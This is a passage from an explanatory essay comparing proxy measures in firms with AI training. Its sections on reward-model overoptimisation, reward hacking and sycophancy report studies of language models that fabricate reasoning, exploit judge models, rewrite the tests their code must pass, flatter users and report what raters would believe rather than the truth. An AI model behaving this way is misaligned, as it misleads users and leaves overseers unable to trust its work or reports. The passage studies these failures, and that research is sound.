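Generating 200 billion answers to each question is impractical, so with these values best-of-*n* would never reach the peak in practice. The experiments stopped at 60,000 answers, and the true reward turns down within that range only if *B* is at least about 0.16 times *A*. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, and a slightly different formula, *d*(*A* − *B* log *d*), fitted those results better.

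Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to *n* = 60,000. The loss term shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

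These curves leave out one source of error because the large reward model is only a stand-in for people. If human raters prefer an answer that merely looks right, the experiment's true reward will count that answer as right.

### What heavy-tailed errors change

With the invoicing company's 100 honestly scored ideas, choosing from a longer list led to more disappointment but also to better ideas, so the curve never turned down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove that true reward always rises with the proxy, though more slowly, when the proxy's errors are unrelated to the true reward and either follow a bell curve or stay within very narrow limits. The fall they observed must therefore have another cause. They attribute it mainly to the reward model's mistakes about answers unlike those in its training data, a case of extremal Goodhart.

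Another possible cause is heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are not very rare. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the proxy's errors follow the same curve, an answer with a proxy score of 10 has an expected quality of 5, half its score, as with the company's ideas. Suppose instead that errors ten times as large are only a hundred times as rare. An answer with a score of 10 then has an expected quality of about 0.3, and one with a score of 100 only about 0.03, because such scores almost always come from a huge error in scoring an ordinary answer.

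With these errors, selecting more strongly for a high proxy score first improves the answers and then brings them back to the average, while the proxy score rises without limit. Quality does not fall below the average as long as the errors are unrelated to it. Optimisation does active harm only if the proxy overrates bad answers in particular, or if the system takes resources from something the proxy omits.

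### How much optimisation the data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive how far a developer should optimise a model against a reward model, given the number of human comparisons, *M*, behind the reward model. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M* or of the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. If a developer has few comparisons, permitting more divergence gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow about as fast as log *M*, which is very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

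Aouad and colleagues tested this formula using a large reward model in place of people, three sizes of smaller reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best achievable reward. Plain log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, and did slightly better than the formula when the comparisons were noisy. This is good evidence that the returns from more data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. They have yet to test the formula with human preferences.

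Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that developers cannot fully express what they want, that training never perfectly satisfies even the stated objective, and that nobody can find the point where optimisation becomes harmful before reaching it. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. The successful prediction up to 60,000 answers is weak evidence against their third claim, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton could fit their curve only with the true score for every answer, and a developer who had that score would not need a proxy.

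### Reward hacking in recent language models

Language models have more ways to hack a reward than an agent in a racing game, because they can write almost anything and increasingly use software tools. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compressing many human aims into one score. A weak checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and training will then favour the fabrication if it is easier to produce.

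Wang and colleagues classify the behaviour that results from proxy objectives according to what it exploits. A model may add surface features that tend to raise scores, such as length or an authoritative tone. If the reward depends only on the answer, the model may reach the right one through a shortcut and invent the reasoning. It may exploit the blind spots of the AI model that judges it. A model with access to tools can also change the test, for example by rewriting the checks that its code is supposed to pass. They hypothesise that capable models can progress from the simpler kinds of behaviour to the more serious ones.

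Such behaviour makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have managed some of the tasks without cheating.

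## Models trained to win approval, and how far the comparison with firms goes

Nobody can write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, so developers of chat assistants ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the assistant on those choices. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, uses human approval as a proxy for helpfulness.

Suppose the invoicing company wants its assistant to advise customers on late payers. It starts with a language model that another firm has *pretrained* to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Its engineers collect several thousand good answers and train the model to imitate them, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. The model then writes two answers to each of many new questions, and people pick the one they prefer. The engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers.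 Usually, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if they differ by 1 and 88 per cent if they differ by 2. Finally, the engineers train the assistant by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. Wang and colleagues explain that developers also subtract a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for moving too far from the starting model.

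Training with a reward model is the machine learning method closest to building for presumed demand, because its target is a forecast of approval. The people who choose between answers are often paid raters who have never sent an invoice. They guess what a plumber would find helpful, and the reward model predicts their guesses. The comparison is inexact because a reward model learns from thousands of real choices, whereas presumed demand rests on no evidence from behaviour. But those choices only show which answer people like when they read it, and the company wants the answer that gets the invoice paid.

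### Assistants that agree with the user

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to say what its user or rater is likely to approve of rather than what is accurate or useful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and changed it. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When users asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

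To find out whether human feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, using 23 features such as which answer was more truthful. They then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

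They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, with 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the false answer 45 per cent of the time. This was a severe test, because each false answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-*n* selection with the same reward model reduced others.

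### How a small preference grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the process. It treats training as reweighting the answers the model could already give. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by *e* to the power of (β × reward), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

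Suppose a plumber wrongly believes he can add 20 per cent to any late invoice, and asks the assistant to confirm it. If every answer that agrees with him scores 1 point more than every answer that corrects him, each one-unit increase in β multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. The starting shares in the table are invented.

| Agreeing answers before training | Which answers score 1 point more | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
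|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Those that agree | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| 1% | Those that agree | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 20% | Those that correct him | 8% | 3% | 1% |

The same procedure can therefore increase sycophancy or nearly remove it, depending on which answers it rewards. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake at the start also changes much less.

Shapira and colleagues trace whether the reward favours agreement or correction back to the raters' preferences. Under the usual scoring rule, this depends on the average log-odds of preferring agreement, rather than how often raters prefer it. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers, each with one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. In nine pairs, 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing answer. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that only 1 per cent do. The strong preference in that pair outweighs the mild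 ones in the other nine, so the average log-odds is slightly below zero and the reward favours correction.

They then measured how often real reward models give agreement a higher score than correction. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. With best-of-*n* selection, sycophancy became more common on those questions as *n* grew, and less common on the others. The experiment did not rely on the theory's assumptions of unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

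Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since a rater who shares the misconception will like having it confirmed. If they are right, the invoicing company would get more sycophancy by collecting ratings from the plumber who asked about the late fee than from a stranger.

### Is preference training the main cause?

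Several studies from late 2026 suggest that much of the sycophancy is present before preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

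One reason may be that fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. The most sycophantic datasets, judged by the models' internal activity, were all fine-tuning data. But Yang and colleagues point out that larger AI models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. The small models could therefore have learned some of their sycophancy by imitating larger models that had acquired it from training on human approval.

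In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) find that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. When the question contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards B, and they shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving a professor's claim more weight is sensible up to a point, because professors are more often right.

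In conversation, by contrast, the pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. The released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their highest-confidence ones. This behaviour came from the training after pretraining, but not always from the preference stage. In one model family, the fine-tuned version gave way most often, and preference training reduced the problem.

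People's preference for agreeable answers may also be weaker than critics assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim deserves correction. They graded answers in three datasets of human choices. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in a dataset that sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values.

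People often preferred agreement when it was appropriate, such as when the user was right. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The developer's choice of whom to ask, and how, therefore affects what the reward model learns. Meta trains assistants and has an interest in the answer, but it published the study's code.

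The same study found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A profile, like the chief executive's remarks about AI, suggests what the listener would like to hear.

In these studies, preference training is one cause among several, and often a minor one in small open models. The studies cannot rule out a larger role in the most widely used assistants, because the developers don't release a copy of the model from each stage of training.

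### What flattery does to users

Sycophancy would matter less if users noticed and disliked it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The requests included 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute and the community voted that they had. The models told the user that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases. The Decoder describes a similar post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

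Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds talking to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model about a conflict from their own lives.

| Difference made by the sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
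|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on their ratings would have chosen the model that made them less inclined to apologise.

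The experiments recorded what people intended just after the conversation, so they don't show whether anyone later apologised. They also compared one AI model with another, and part of the difference may come from the second model persuading people to apologise. The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. It reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

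### Reporting what a person would believe

Raters can penalise a flattering answer only if they recognise that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues asked people without internet access to choose between a persuasive false answer and a helpful correction. People usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, takes this worry further. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the picture still shows it. The system's internal workings might represent the theft, so the developers want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

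Developers can reward correct answers only in cases they understand themselves. In those cases, a system would score equally well whether it reported what its internal workings represent or predicted what a person watching the footage would believe and reported that. The two methods give different answers only when the person is fooled. If the developers were also fooled in some of the training cases, the system that reports human beliefs would score higher, because it would match their mistakes.

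An assistant could do something similar at the invoicing company. Suppose it has data showing that a client's email server rejected a reminder, but the customer's screen shows "sent". If the raters see only the screen, they will mark "yes, your client has the reminder" as correct. Training on their ratings then favours an answer that the assistant's data contradicts.

The vault is a thought experiment, so it does not show that trained models behave this way. The misattributed poems are a mild version of the problem, since the assistants could name the right poet but went along with the user's mistake. A researcher who knew the poet could catch that error, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu are concerned with questions that nobody can check.

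### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released and later withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. This is the clearest case of a company training a model on one measure of approval and then choosing it by another. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trained its updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users, and chose how much weight to give each signal. For this update it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was often useful. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its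 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, which the company describes as a proxy for how useful the model is to users. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

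OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' misgivings, which they could not quantify, were reason enough to hold back an update with good figures. It released the update because users in the test had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account it published first, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

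The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both used thumbs-up ratings, which show that a user liked an answer on reading it. The test also drew on users' choices between answers and their patterns of use. If people like flattery at first, both the training and the test will favour it. The testers' impressions were vaguer but came from a different source, so they could reveal an error that did not show in the figures.

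The users who pressed the buttons had also asked the questions, which is the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Only OpenAI could retrain the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. The equivalent at the invoicing company would be for executives to hold back the assistant because two support staff disliked its advice to customers, even though weekly openings had risen.

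### Tuning a model for voters

Developers also compete for the approval of strangers on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes. A high ranking attracts customers and press coverage, so developers have a reason to build what the voters like.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before a release and withdraw scores they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Even without any tuning, choosing the best score favours a company because the top score is likely to have been raised by chance, an effect called the winner's curse. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points (an invented figure), the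 best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Companies could also learn from the votes. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Even limited extra data could improve a model's performance by up to 112 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the same source. Part of that gain could be real improvement on the kinds of question people ask, but the paper concludes that models become fitted to the Arena rather than better in general. In the votes that Meta's researchers later graded, Arena voters favoured agreeable answers even on mistaken moral claims, which suggests one way this could happen.

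### How similar are firms and trained models?

In both firms and model training, people who want a hard-to-observe result rely on a forecast of what others will like.

| | The invoicing company | A model trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Executives, who may want different things | Developers, who can write down only part of what they want |
| What the proxy is | Beliefs about customers and investors, a superior's approval, usage figures | A reward model's forecast of which answer people will prefer |
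| What does the optimising | Staff who want bonuses or promotion, and executives who choose among their proposals | A training program that adjusts the model to raise its reward |
| How errors surface | Colleagues object, customers complain or cancel | Testers notice, users complain, researchers compare versions |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a badly specified reward to an employment contract that doesn't cover every situation. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which summarises their argument, uses the term *complete contingent contract* for one that states what the employee should do in every circumstance, and notes that attempts to write one become complex and strange. Employers manage without one because human contracts depend on a structure outside the document.

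The invoicing company's contract with a support employee, for instance, doesn't forbid her to tell a plumber that an invoice has been paid when it hasn't. She won't do so, even if it would improve her satisfaction score, because she knows why he is asking, her colleagues would think badly of her, and her employer could dismiss her for dishonesty. If her manager told her to do it anyway, she could refuse. A reward for satisfied customers includes none of these restraints, so if false reassurance earns a higher score, training will make it more common. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can replicate how people connect a contract with the structure around it.

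Language models have since narrowed this difference. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can usually explain why a plumber needs to know whether he has been paid, and it can object to an instruction. But a model can understand a norm without following it, and training can make it less likely to follow the norm if raters prefer answers that break it. The same is true of people to some extent. Wells Fargo's employees knew that customers had not asked for the accounts they opened, and Amazon's engineers knew that their overnight agents were doing pointless work. The outside structure makes such behaviour less common in firms but doesn't prevent it.

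The comparison is weaker on motive, because a training program has none. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, the product manager believes one thing and reports another because he wants the bonus. In Shapira and colleagues' account, training produces sycophancy just by making some of the model's possible answers more likely than others. Counting sycophantic answers cannot show whether a trained model could come to have something like an aim of its own.

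This affects what happens when the reward stops. If the company abolishes the bonus, the product manager no longer has a reason to slant his next report. A model keeps the habits it learned in training even after the reward is gone, and OpenAI had to restore an earlier version to get rid of them. In this respect the model is more like a product team that copied pop-ups from the most successful team without learning why they worked.

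Some causes of unwanted features in firms have no clear counterpart in a single training run. Companies copy their rivals partly to look up to date to investors and the press, and people in a meeting may all hide the same doubt. A model in training also imitates, but it does so because pretraining and fine-tuning reward it for reproducing text. The social pressures act on its developers instead. A company may train its model to climb a leaderboard because investors watch the leaderboard, or add an assistant to its products because its competitors have.

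Training runs are also much easier to study than firms. Yang and colleagues could give the same questions to a model before and after preference training, and a developer can train two copies that differ only in their reward. Nobody can rerun Amazon's phone project with a chief executive who withholds his opinion. Experiments on models can show that optimising a forecast of approval is enough to produce flattery, even if nobody intends to flatter, but they cannot measure how much of what firms build comes from the same cause.

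## Keeping the work tied to the goal

The invoicing company can change how it makes its next decision, but the right change depends on what caused the problem. The executives can learn from a customer trial whether anyone wants the assistant, but the trial won't help if the product manager is afraid to report the result. Cancelling his bonus won't help if he sincerely believes that customers want the assistant.

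### Asking customers for a commitment

Customers give up nothing by ticking "yes" in a survey, so they may do it just to be polite. Politeness alone is less likely to make them pay in advance, sign an order or spend an hour setting up a rough version, because these commit their money or time. An order they can cancel for free is little better evidence of demand than a survey answer.

Suppose the assistant would cost $60,000 a year to run and the company would charge $10 a month for it. To cover that cost, the company needs 500 of its 4,000 customers, or 12.5 per cent, to pay (all the figures in this test are invented). It picks 200 customers at random, tells them that the assistant doesn't exist yet, and asks them to pay for the first three months now, with a refund if the company decides not to build it.

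The executives write down a stopping rule before they send the first offer. They will approach 100 customers and stop if fewer than six pay. Otherwise they will approach the other 100, and build the assistant only if at least 25 of the 200 pay.

| Customers who would really pay | Chance of stopping after 100 | Chance of building |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 6% | 15% |
| 12.5% | 1% | 53% |
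| 15% | Under 1% | 86% |
| 20% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The rule is least reliable near 12.5 per cent, where a wrong decision costs the company little. It works much less well if the executives change it along the way. Suppose they check after every 20 customers and approve the assistant as soon as at least 12.5 per cent of those approached so far have paid. If only 10 per cent of all customers would pay, the chance of approval rises from 15 per cent to more than half, because three buyers among the first 20 are enough.

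After a failed test, someone will probably suggest that the price was too high. The executives can test a lower price, but they need a new rule that requires more buyers. Each extra attempt also gives a poor idea another chance to pass by luck.

Asking for money can also lead a company to reject a good product, because people may refuse to pay for something unfamiliar that they would value after a week's use. In that case, the free four-week trial described earlier is a better test. Buyers may also regret their purchase, so the company should count how many renew after three months.

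### Hearing from staff before the boss speaks

In the earlier example, the chief executive's estimate had an error variance of 1 without a report and 0.83 with a report slanted by a clear hint of her view. Five managers' reports slanted in the same way reduce it only to 0.81. If all five managers write down their estimates before she says anything, and each has separate evidence, the error variance falls to 0.17.

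Written judgements also help with pluralistic ignorance. If five executives each write down their doubts about the assistant and then read one another's answers, none of them has to be the first to object aloud.

The chief executive may know facts her staff need, such as that the company only has enough money for nine months. She can share those facts but withhold her conclusion until everyone has answered. It is rather late to do this for the assistant, because she has already brought up AI twice. Anonymous answers make it safer to disagree with her, but she then can't reward whoever turns out to be right.

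A written doubt doesn't stop a project if the person who wants the project also decides whether it continues. The Fire Phone's staff argued with Jeff Bezos and then deferred to him. The invoicing company could give an outside director the power to stop the assistant if it fails the test, because the director's pay and position don't depend on the chief executive.

A director who gets the blame for bad launches but no credit for good ones will stop too many projects. He also depends on the project team for information, and outside directors often keep their doubts to themselves. The company can reduce these problems by basing his power to stop projects on the written rule, sending him the test results directly and having him record a decision whether or not he stops the project.

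### Weaker bonuses and personal judgement

In 1992 the retailer Sears abolished commission for mechanics in its car-repair shops after they misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) uses this case to introduce a model of when a firm should weaken a bonus and when it should rely on a supervisor's judgement instead.

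In the model, a worker's effort sometimes raises the measure by more than it is worth to the firm and sometimes by less. The worker knows which situation applies, but the firm doesn't. On average the measure is accurate. If a bonus of 1 would pay the worker the full value of the work when the measure is perfect, the best bonus is

1 / (1 + *v*)

where *v* is the variance of the measure's response to a unit of valuable work.

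Suppose that in half the weeks, an engineer's work adds twice as much to the feature count as it is worth, and in the other half it adds nothing to the count. The ratio of count to worth then has a variance of 1, so the best bonus is half the full one. The full bonus would make her work twice as hard as she should in the overcounted weeks and not at all in the others, and the extra effort would cancel out everything the company gained. The half bonus gives her the right incentive in the overcounted weeks but still none in the others, so the company gets half the attainable surplus.

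A supervisor can use a discretionary bonus to reward work that a count of output misses. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, workers typically received about half their pay for the number of items they produced and the other half as a year-end bonus. Supervisors based the bonus on qualities such as dependability and cooperation.

No court can enforce a promise to reward good judgement, so workers have to trust the firm. If the invoicing company promises an engineer $10,000 and then withholds it by claiming that her work was poor, it saves the money now but loses the benefit of her trust in later years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, it gains by keeping its word only if that trust is worth at least $1,000 a year (invented figures). A very good objective measure of her work can make the promise less believable, because the company could manage almost as well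 without her trust. A poor measure can make the promise more believable if it makes the relationship more profitable, because the company then has more to lose by breaking its word.

Subjective evaluation also brings back the problem of pleasing the boss. Baker and colleagues note that workers may concentrate on whatever their supervisor likes, regardless of its value to the firm. They suggest using several evaluators with different biases, or keeping the evaluators' identities confidential, as universities do in some promotion decisions. Several evaluators help less if they share a bias. The strangers on Google's promotion committees, for example, still favoured work they could see in a file.

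The company could also use several objective measures. In the surrogation experiments, people paid on more than one measure were less likely to confuse any of them with the goal. But each extra measure takes time to collect and adds its own errors, and staff may still neglect anything the measures don't cover.

### Hiding the weights

An employer can tell staff what it measures without telling them how much each measure will count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed something similar for civil service exams in 1830, arguing that candidates would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which parts the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who needs work on two tasks and an employee who privately knows which one is easier for him. If he knows how much each task counts, he does too much of the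 easier one. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two bonus rules, each favouring a different task.

In an extreme version with invented numbers, an engineer has ten units of effort to divide between features and reliability. A coin toss at the end of the year decides which one pays $1,000 a unit, and the other pays nothing. If he spends all ten units on features, he gets $10,000 or nothing. If he splits them evenly, he gets $5,000 for certain. Both choices average $5,000, so an engineer who dislikes risk will prefer the even split. If he finds features somewhat easier, he might spend seven units on features and three on reliability, and get either $7,000 or $3,000.

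The employee will want higher pay for the remaining uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some openly announced rule does better than hidden weights if the employer already knows the employee's preferences, if the employee isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't much need the two tasks in balance. Hidden weights are most useful when employees only slightly prefer one task to the other.

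The coin toss also needs a measure of each task, so it cannot help with reliability if nobody can measure an engineer's contribution to it. A useless measure on the list will still attract effort, as token counts did at Amazon. Manheim adds that secrecy can make a system seem unfair and damage trust.

An easier precaution, which Manheim calls *pre-gaming*, is to imagine how people could exploit a measure before adopting it. If the executives had spent an hour asking how a team might raise weekly openings without helping a plumber, somebody would probably have thought of a pop-up. Pre-gaming catches only the tricks that the participants can think of.

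### Checking a launch after a year

A two-week experiment can show that customers open the assistant when it is new. To find out whether it still helps a year later, the company can keep a random group of customers, called a *holdout*, without it. By comparing the two groups, the executives can separate the assistant's effect from the effects of the season and other changes that reach both groups.

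Suppose the company withholds the assistant from 400 customers and gives it to the other 3,600. Customers' average times to payment typically differ by 12 days (an invented figure). Chance alone will shift the difference between the two groups by about 0.6 days. The company has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of 1.8 days, such as a fall from 31 days to a little over 29, but it will probably miss an improvement of half a day.

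The 400 customers go without something that may be useful, and the engineers have to maintain two versions of the software. The company can also withhold all of a year's new features from one group of customers. If six features each seemed to save half a day when tested alone, but customers with all six get paid only one day sooner than this group, the separate results were too optimistic or the features overlap.

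A test should also include *guardrails*, which are measures that a change must not make worse. For the assistant, these might be failed reminders, support messages and cancellations. An assistant that gets invoices paid sooner by sending clients rude messages could increase cancellations. A test may show no significant harm only because it is too small to detect it. Adding guardrails makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent guardrails, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one. The executives need to decide in advance how large a loss would stop the launch.

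The winner's curse remains even in a well-run test. The company can correct for it much as it would correct the managers' scores, by moving a surprising result towards the average of past results, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. The corrected estimate is

average past gain + *w* × (measured gain − average past gain)

where *w* is the variance of the real gains from past ideas, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's error. Suppose past changes raised the share of customers who chase a late invoice by 0.2 percentage points on average, and their real effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A new test measures a gain of 2.3 points, with a typical error of one point. Then *w* is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the corrected estimate is about 0.6 points (all invented figures).

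The record of past tests has to include the failures, or the average past gain will be too high. Shrinkage can also underestimate the gain from an idea unlike anything the company has tried, because past results are then a poor guide.

### How Amazon repaired a measure

Amazon once revised a measure several times after finding that staff could raise it without helping customers. Bryar and Carr, two former Amazon executives, describe this in *Working Backwards*, which Commoncog's *Amazon’s Category Expansion* quotes at length.

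As Amazon expanded from books into other products, its managers wanted to offer customers a better selection. They judged the retail teams by the number of new product pages. The teams added thousands of pages and sometimes bought stock that few people wanted. Storage costs rose but sales did not, and the unwanted items took up warehouse space needed for popular ones. Bryar did not blame the teams, because they had done what Amazon asked.

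| Measure | How a team could still raise it without serving customers |
|---|---|
| Number of product pages | Add products that nobody looks for |
| Number of times customers viewed the pages | List popular products that are out of stock |
| Share of page views where the product was in stock | Keep the product where it takes a long time to deliver |
| Share of page views where the product was in stock and ready for two-day shipping | Neglect price or quality, which the measure leaves out |

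Amazon kept the last measure. Bezos worried it was too narrow, but Jeff Wilke, another executive, argued it would improve the whole retail business, and they agreed to try it for a while. Bryar says sales rose when teams improved it, and that finding it probably took a little over a year.

Bryar also explains why Amazon weighted products by page views rather than sales. Suppose customers view two products 100 times each, and one is always in stock while the other never is. The in-stock score is 50 per cent if weighted by views but 100 per cent if weighted by sales, because nobody can buy the out-of-stock product and it drops out of the calculation.

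Amazon could make these repairs because its leaders met weekly to compare measures that teams could control, such as selection, with results such as sales. When a team's measure rose but sales did not, they changed the measure. Each change removed a particular way of scoring well without serving customers. The invoicing company's executives instead kept the same measure and raised the minimum forecast for new features from 500 users to 800.

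These revisions took leaders' time every week and required data on a huge catalogue. The method also works less well when results arrive slowly or have many causes. Bryar and Carr describe a success at their own former company, and sales, which are themselves a proxy, may have risen partly for other reasons.

The invoicing company could follow the same steps. It could count the questions the assistant answered instead of the times customers opened it, then switch to counting the late invoices that customers chased after using it. It could check each measure against how soon customers get paid.

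### The four-hour target in English hospitals

Critics of targets often cite the English National Health Service, which from 2001 gave each hospital organisation an annual star rating based on about 50 targets. Managers of organisations that did badly risked public criticism and dismissal. One target was for hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports large improvements in the official figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not publish star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of patients on waiting lists, respectively, had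 been waiting that long.

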